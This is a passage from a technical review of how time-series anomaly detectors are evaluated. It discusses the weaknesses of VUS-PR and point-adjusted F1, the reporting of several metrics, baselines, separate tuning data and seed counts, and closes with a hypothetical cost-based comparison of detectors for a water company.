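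Boniol, Tsay and Elmore (2025), in *VUS*, tested how steady metrics remain when scores are noisy, labels are misaligned or the share of anomalies changes. They found ROC-AUC and PR-AUC more suitable than metrics that need a threshold, and the variants with tolerance zones, which they helped to invent, more robust still. Their tests don't address the risk that a detector with no skill scores well. A metric can stay steady under small disturbances and still give a high score to a lucky random walk, as VUS-ROC does in Lyu's results.

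### Have real detectors exploited VUS-PR?

VUS-PR is now a target itself. The TSB-AD benchmark recommends it, *LEAP* uses it as its primary measure, and *No Scale Left Behind* ranks methods by their average VUS-PR. No published study seems to have shown that tuning can raise a real detector's VUS-PR without improving its detection. Lyu's experiments used only noise, and Li and colleagues hand-built the over-long detections that raised VUS-PR in their tests.

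In one test, though, two detectors that did very well under point adjustment scored almost nothing on VUS-PR. Tang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Classification and Reconstruction*, ran 24 earlier detectors on the UCR archive. Anomaly Transformer and DCdetector each had a VUS-PR of about 0.02, close to the 0.01 that Lyu measured for noise, while the best earlier method, based on clustering, had 0.39.

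In *Have an LLM Write Your Anomaly Detector* (Berghaus, 2026), a language model edited a short detection program about 100 times in an hour, and the search kept the version that scored best on artificial anomalies. On TSB-AD, the resulting detectors ranked first on more datasets than any rival by each of four metrics, with the widest lead on point-wise F1 and VUS-PR. If they had gained on VUS-PR merely by stretching their alarms into its tolerance zones, their point-wise F1 should have suffered. On a second benchmark, the detectors were only average on affiliation F1, which Berghaus attributes to their sharp peaks. But the search did not use the real test labels, so these results are weak evidence of what heavy tuning on VUS-PR itself would produce.

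The tolerance zones affect how real detectors rank. In the UCR results from Tang and colleagues, MAUT was slightly ahead of TriAD on PR-AUC (0.238 against 0.224) and far ahead on point-wise F1 (0.302 against 0.168), but TriAD was ahead on VUS-PR (0.276 against 0.237). TriAD may find anomalies whose labels are slightly off, in which case the tolerance is working as intended, or it may raise alarms that are too broad. We can't tell which from the averages.

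Wider buffers also raise the score of random noise. According to *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026), uniform random scores average a VUS-PR of 0.03 on TSB-AD without a buffer and 0.16 with buffers of up to 128 points. The paper proposes choosing a buffer separately for each combination of anomaly and detector, which lowers the random average to 0.04. With ordinary VUS-PR, a score of 0.16 could be well above chance or no better than noise, depending on the buffer. Because the default buffer depends on the period of each series, the score that noise receives also differs between series.

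To test directly whether tuning exploits the tolerance zones in VUS-PR, researchers could tune one detector on the metric and save every version. The tuning would be exploiting the zones if VUS-PR kept rising while alarms ran further past the end of each anomaly and point-wise precision fell. Some anomalies, such as artificial ones, would need exactly known boundaries, because the longer alarms might otherwise be correcting labels that ended too early.

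## Does reporting several metrics help, and what else must an evaluation control?

Reporting several metrics helps if they have different weaknesses and the researcher chooses them before seeing any results. It offers little protection against luck in the test data, which can raise every metric at once. A sound evaluation also needs simple baselines, separate tuning data, and thresholds set without the test labels.

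### What a second metric can expose

A detector that exploits a flaw in one metric will usually do badly on a metric without that flaw. On SWaT, random predictions beat both Anomaly Transformer and PCA on PA-F1 but scored far below them on point-wise F1. Reporting both scores would have shown readers that something was wrong.

Sarfraz and colleagues argue that an evaluation needs two metrics, one point-wise and one range-wise. They compare the task to computer vision, where finding an object and tracing its outline are separate problems. Kim and colleagues similarly proposed PA%K as a supplement to existing metrics.

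The two metrics that Sarfraz and colleagues chose aren't designed to measure how early an alarm comes. A measure of delay could capture this, but *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* points out that adding one creates another trade-off. If one detector raises the alarm ten minutes earlier and another has five fewer false alarms a week, an evaluator can't tell from the scores alone which is better.

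The second metric must also not share the first one's flaw. *Strong Linear Baselines Strike Back* (2026) reports PA-F1 next to a stricter version, in which the detector must flag one of the first five or so points of an anomaly. The stricter version does expose random noise, whose best score drops from 0.95 to about 0.25 with 5% prevalence and segments of 1,000 points. But both versions credit the detector with the whole segment once a detection counts. If a test set has five 1,000-point segments and a detector flags the first five points of each, plus 500 normal points, it scores 0.95 on both metrics, although 95% of its flags are false.

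### Metrics that fail together

Tang and colleagues report point-wise F1, PR-AUC, Range-AUC-PR and VUS-PR. The last three metrics are areas under precision–recall curves, and Range-AUC-PR is essentially VUS-PR with a single buffer width.

In the CoAD paper's results on the UCR archive, Range-AUC-PR and VUS-PR rank the 25 detectors almost identically. They agree on the order of 299 of the 300 possible pairs, and the exception is a pair of closely related methods whose VUS-PR scores differ by 0.0005. Point-wise F1 and VUS-PR disagree on only 16 pairs, though agreement is easy when some detectors score 0.02 and others 0.40. CoAD, the paper's own detector, comes first on all four metrics. That is good evidence for it, but the metrics overlap so much that it is closer to two separate results than to four.

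Lyu recommends reporting any ROC metric only with a PR counterpart. This is a better way to pick a pair because those two families disagree most. A researcher could also use the formal properties in *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* to find a second metric that satisfies a property the first one violates.

### More metrics, more winners

Suppose ten detectors are equally good, so each has a 10% chance of coming first on any metric. With five independent metrics, the chance that a given detector comes first on at least one is

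1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41

With five metrics on each of two benchmarks, a new detector that is only as good as the old one has a 65% chance of winning on at least one metric. A researcher who reports only that metric can often claim an improvement that doesn't exist. Real metrics overlap, which lowers this chance, but a researcher may have many more results to choose from. *TimeSeriesBench* evaluates 17 methods in more than 168 settings. Its leaderboard shows all the settings, but someone writing a paper could report only a few.

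Coming first on every metric is much harder, but it is impressive only when the metrics differ. In the same example, the chance of coming first on all five by luck is one in 100,000 if the metrics are independent and one in ten if they always agree.

Park and Kang (2026), in *PaAno*, come close to that case. They report three point-wise and three range-wise metrics, including ROC areas, PR areas and F1 scores. PaAno ranks first on all six in the single-sensor part of TSB-AD. In the multi-sensor part, it ranks first on five and ties for first on the sixth. The metrics don't measure the same thing, since a version of PCA ranks second by VUS-PR but eleventh by ROC-AUC.

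### Averaging the metrics

Averaging several metrics removes the choice of which to report, but the average becomes a new single target. A detector can then offset a loss on a sound metric with a gain on a flawed one. On SWaT, PCA leads Anomaly Transformer by 0.068 on point-wise F1, but the lead shrinks to 0.011 when point-wise F1 and PA-F1 are averaged with equal weight.

Averaging several metrics can still reduce noise. In the earlier example of forty detectors, the discrepancy between metric and quality had a standard deviation of 0.04, and the winner's real lead was 0.019. Averaging four metrics with independent discrepancies would halve that standard deviation and raise the winner's expected real lead to 0.031. But if the discrepancies have a correlation of 0.9, the expected lead only reaches 0.020. A correlation that high is plausible because all four metrics would score the same run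 on the same test data, so a lucky random seed would improve all of them.

### Pareto selection

Another option is to keep every Pareto-optimal detector. A detector is Pareto-optimal if no other detector is at least as good on all metrics and better on at least one. This avoids having to weight the metrics.

However, the rule eliminates fewer candidates as the number of metrics grows. Among forty candidates that differ only by chance, about four are Pareto-optimal on average with two independent metrics, and about 24 with five. A single flawed metric can also keep a useless detector from being eliminated. In the SWaT comparison, random predictions, Anomaly Transformer and PCA are all Pareto-optimal, and random predictions qualify because they have the highest PA-F1.

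In *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Process-Complex Industrial Time Series*, Krasnikov, Meitz and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on data from industrial machines and tested them on 46 complete production processes, 22 of them anomalous. They then set thresholds with a genetic algorithm that searched for values that were Pareto-optimal for precision, recall, accuracy and F1.

These four metrics provide much less variety than the number suggests, because all of them come from the same table of correct and incorrect flags. F1 depends only on precision p and recall r, and can't fall if neither of them falls. With 22 anomalous and 24 normal processes,

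accuracy = (24 + 22r × (2 − 1/p)) / 46

As long as precision is at least 0.5, accuracy also can't fall unless precision or recall falls. In that range, a search over all four metrics keeps the same thresholds as a search over precision and recall. The genetic algorithm was also unnecessary, because each process has a single error score and there are therefore at most 47 different outcomes to check.

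The search used the labels of the test processes, which matters more than the choice of metrics. The best autoencoder had an average F1 of 0.991, and Krasnikov and colleagues rightly call their results a best case, not a deployment configuration. The baseline, an Isolation Forest, averaged 0.120. Flagging all 46 processes would have given an F1 of 0.65, so the forest's threshold evidently wasn't the one that maximized its F1. Part of the gap between the two methods may therefore come from differences in how their thresholds were set.

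### When several metrics do work

The weaknesses above suggest how to make reporting several metrics a real safeguard. Choosing the metrics before the first test run and reporting all of them removes the 41% problem and shows readers where the detector lost. The metrics also need different failure modes, or a detector that exploits one will do well on the rest too.

At least one metric should play no part in tuning. If a researcher tunes on all of them together, the search can find a detector that exploits each one a little. An untouched metric may reveal this Goodhart effect, but the check only works once or twice, because a researcher who adjusts the detector until it passes has made that metric another tuning target.

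A metric that wasn't used for tuning can reveal flaws in the one that was, but only data that played no part in tuning can show whether the detector scored well on this particular test set by chance.

### Baselines and thresholds

Random scores and untrained networks show how much of a detector's result comes from the metric or the dataset. Sarfraz and colleagues propose several more baselines. The simplest is the training-range rule from their WADI test, which they regard as the minimum any advanced method should beat. They also test the building blocks of larger networks by themselves, such as a single attention block. If a network built from many such blocks does no better than one of them, the rest of its design has added nothing.

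A missing baseline can make weak results look strong. *Benchmarking IoT Time-Series AD with Event-Level Augmentations* (Zhevnenko, Kovalenko and colleagues, 2026) lists F1 scores between 0.825 and 0.91 for 14 detectors on simulated data from a chemical plant. Faults take up 70% of each simulation. If the test set has the same proportion, flagging everything would score about 0.824, barely below several of the detectors.

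The same paper selects thresholds on validation data and keeps them fixed for the test, on the grounds that nobody can recalibrate a detector when a sensor fails. This prevents the inflated scores that come from choosing the threshold with the best F1 on the test data. Researchers who can't spare labelled anomalies for validation can set the threshold on normal data instead.

### Separate tuning series and TSB-AD

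Liu and Paparrizos built TSB-AD to address both flawed data and inconsistent tuning. They started with 13 single-sensor and 20 multi-sensor public datasets, and turned some of the multi-sensor series into single-sensor ones. Four people then removed series with problems such as inconsistent labels or an unrealistic share of anomalies. They also ran detectors to help judge the labels. The final collection has 1,070 series, more than four times as many as any earlier curated collection. For the single-sensor evaluation set, they sampled fewer series from large collections such as UCR and Yahoo so that a method can't win the benchmark by doing well on one of them.

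Liu and Paparrizos decided which of the converted series to keep by scoring several detectors on each one and recording the best result. They kept series that were in the top 40% on every measure they used. This removes series with meaningless labels, but it also removes anomalies that no existing detector can find, so a new detector that excels at finding them would get less credit than it deserves. They later recognise well-labelled but difficult anomalies as a separate category when assessing the labels, which may limit the problem.

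TSB-AD's separate tuning series keep design choices independent of the evaluation series only if researchers make those choices on the tuning series. Park and Kang tuned hyperparameters on the tuning series, but compared variants of their design on the evaluation series. The final design has a VUS-PR of 0.530 on the single-sensor series, and a variant with a slightly different training schedule has 0.529. Such comparisons are standard, and nothing suggests that they guided the design. If they did, the design was partly chosen on the same series used to evaluate it. *LEAP* avoids this doubt by comparing designs only on the tuning series.

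A public evaluation set also becomes less reliable as more people use it, because even if every researcher uses it only once, those with good results are more likely to publish. *No Scale Left Behind* notes that the TSB-AD repository contains 822 single-sensor series outside the tuning set, and that the standard evaluation uses 350 of them. The other 472 could provide a fresh check on the top-ranked methods, although they presumably come mostly from the large collections that were reduced by sampling.

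### How many runs?

Lyu's main recommendation is to disclose how many runs produced a reported score, so that readers can correct for luck. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.01, the best of five runs is on average 0.012 above the mean, and the best of ten is 0.015 above it. An average over all runs needs no such correction. Park and Kang, for example, repeat each experiment ten times and report the average.

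Running a detector with several seeds also shows which differences are too small to interpret. Zhevnenko and colleagues treat differences of up to 0.01 or 0.02 in F1 as statistically insignificant across their three seeds. Their top three detectors on SWaT scored 0.815, 0.804 and 0.80, so their order means very little.

### Tests with failing sensors

A detector can pass all these checks and still fail when the equipment changes. Zhevnenko and colleagues therefore add noise, drift and sensor failures to the test data. They use validation data to set the severity of each disturbance and freeze it before testing, so nobody can choose the severity that makes a favoured detector look best.

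On SWaT, the disturbances changed the ranking. On clean data, GBAD, a graph-based autoencoder, had an F1 of 0.804, and MTAD-GAT, another graph-based network, had 0.762. With added noise, GBAD fell to 0.677 and MTAD-GAT to 0.756.

They also tried to speed up a third detector, GANF, which learns how the sensors depend on each other. Replacing the learned dependencies with a fixed graph raised F1 on clean data by 0.5% to 1%, which a researcher could have reported as a new record. But under drift, F1 fell by 0.07 to 0.08 for the faster version, compared with about 0.01 for the original. No metric computed on the clean data alone could have shown this.

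The simulated faults need to resemble those at the actual plant. Multiplying every sensor's readings by a smoothly growing factor is a crude model of ageing equipment, and a researcher could tune a detector to withstand exactly these disturbances.

### Should the application decide?

Röchner, Kammler and colleagues (2025), in *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection*, object to a single overall ranking of detectors. Their main example is a deliberately trivial detector called Quantiles, which scores each example by the share of its features that lie below the 5th or above the 95th percentile of the training data. On ADBench, a collection of mostly non-sequential datasets, Quantiles had the second-best average rank of five methods by ROC-AUC, slightly ahead of two deep detectors, though the differences were not statistically significant. Yet it can't find an anomaly in the middle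 of a ring of normal points, because no single feature of that anomaly is extreme.

They conclude that averaging over very different datasets hides what a method can and can't do. They want benchmarks to group applications into scenarios by shared properties, such as the type of anomaly, the need for real-time results and the relative importance of precision and recall. The scenario would then determine the metric. They suggest PR-AUC where false alarms do the most harm, as in intrusion detection, and ROC-AUC where the main risk is missing an anomaly, as in medical diagnosis.

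Röchner and colleagues raise the objection that more objectives make it easier to find one on which a new method wins. They reply that the scenario should set the objectives, not the method, and that researchers can still report common metrics alongside. This works only if someone other than the method's inventor defines the scenario, or at least if the scenario is defined first. Otherwise, researchers can choose a favourable scenario instead of a favourable metric. Röchner and colleagues also propose formalising a scenario only if it covers a minimum number of applications, which would help.

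*TimeSeriesBench* already bases its scoring on what operators of software systems need. It limits the delay and gives longer incidents more weight. An incident of k points gets a weight of ln(k + e), so one of 1,000 points counts 2.7 times as much as one of ten points, instead of 100 times. That is more sensible than PA-F1, but the choice of a logarithm is still a guess. An operator who knows what a missed incident and a false alarm cost can use those amounts directly.

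### What recent papers do

No one seems to have published a count of how many papers follow these practices. *Future of Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Zhong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) counts publications from 2015 to 2025 by type of method, but not by evaluation method. It describes evaluation standards as unreliable and warns that widely used metrics are prone to inflation. The examples below all date from 2026 and show the range of current practice, but they aren't a representative sample.

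| | Main metrics | How the paper sets thresholds or hyperparameters |
|---|---|---|
| *LLM-Generated Feature Pools for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) | VUS-PR | On tuning series |
| *Matrix Profile for Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) | VUS-PR | On tuning series |
| *No Scale Left Behind* | ROC-AUC, PR-AUC, VUS-ROC, VUS-PR | On tuning series |
| Park and Kang | The same four, plus point-wise and range-wise F1 | On tuning series |
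| Zhevnenko and colleagues | F1 | Threshold from validation data |
| Krasnikov and colleagues | F1 | Threshold from test labels |
| *Strong Linear Baselines Strike Back* | PA-F1, with and without a limit on delay | Best threshold on test labels |

Separate tuning series are the clearest improvement, and the TSB-AD benchmark provides them. The first four papers all use TSB-AD, as does *PaAno+* (2026). Of these papers, *LLM-Generated Feature Pools for Time Series Anomaly Detection* separates tuning from evaluation most carefully. It scored the 350 evaluation series exactly once, after freezing every design choice. *TAB* (2025) is another benchmark that tries to standardise datasets and protocols.

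The papers are less consistent about reporting several metrics. TSB-AD provides nine, but two of the papers focus on VUS-PR because the benchmark's makers recommend it as the main measure. Following that recommendation at least prevents them from choosing a favourable metric after seeing the results. But if VUS-PR has a flaw that detectors can exploit, readers can't detect it from these papers' results.

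Point adjustment is also still used. *Strong Linear Baselines Strike Back* acknowledges that it can inflate scores, but labels the adjusted score just "F1" in its tables. A reader who skips the metric descriptions could easily compare it with another paper's point-wise F1.

### Choosing between two detectors

Suppose a water company wants to choose between an autoencoder and a forecasting network. It estimates that a missed incident costs $10,000 and a false alarm $100, and that an alarm is useless if it comes more than 30 minutes after an incident starts. It has labelled data from several months, with one reading a minute. It could proceed as follows:

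1. Write down the metrics before running anything. The company tunes on VUS-PR and decides on total cost, which plays no part in tuning.
2. Set aside the last 100 days, which contain 20 incidents, for the test. Tune both detectors on earlier data, with the same number of attempts for each.
3. Set each threshold on earlier normal data, so that it gives one false alarm every two days. Then freeze everything.
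4. Train each network with five seeds, run each version once on the test data and report the median run by cost, along with the spread.
5. Put PCA and random alarms through the same test.

The results might look like this:

| | Autoencoder | Forecaster | PCA | Random alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VUS-PR | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Incidents caught within 30 minutes | 12 | 16 | 13 | 0.2 |
| False alarms | 40 | 90 | 60 | 50 |
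| Total cost | $84,000 | $49,000 | $76,000 | $203,000 |

The autoencoder has the highest VUS-PR but costs more than PCA, so its advantage on the tuned metric didn't carry over to what the company needs. The forecaster costs the least, even though it raised far more false alarms than its threshold was meant to allow, a problem that a best-F1 threshold would have hidden.

Twenty incidents is a small sample. If the forecaster caught five incidents that the autoencoder missed, and the autoencoder caught one that the forecaster missed, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance more than one time in five. But the company can choose without being certain. The forecaster's 50 extra false alarms cost $5,000, so it pays off if it catches one more incident than the autoencoder every 200 days. With the results in the table, it would remain cheaper unless a false alarm cost more than $800.

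Before installing the forecaster, the company should repeat the test with simulated sensor failures and drift, at levels fixed in advance. Suppose the forecaster then catches 13 incidents with 110 false alarms, and the autoencoder catches 11 with 45. The costs rise to $81,000 for the forecaster and $94,500 for the autoencoder, so the forecaster is still cheaper, but by much less. The company could install the forecaster and run the autoencoder silently alongside it until enough new incidents have occurred to compare them more reliably.
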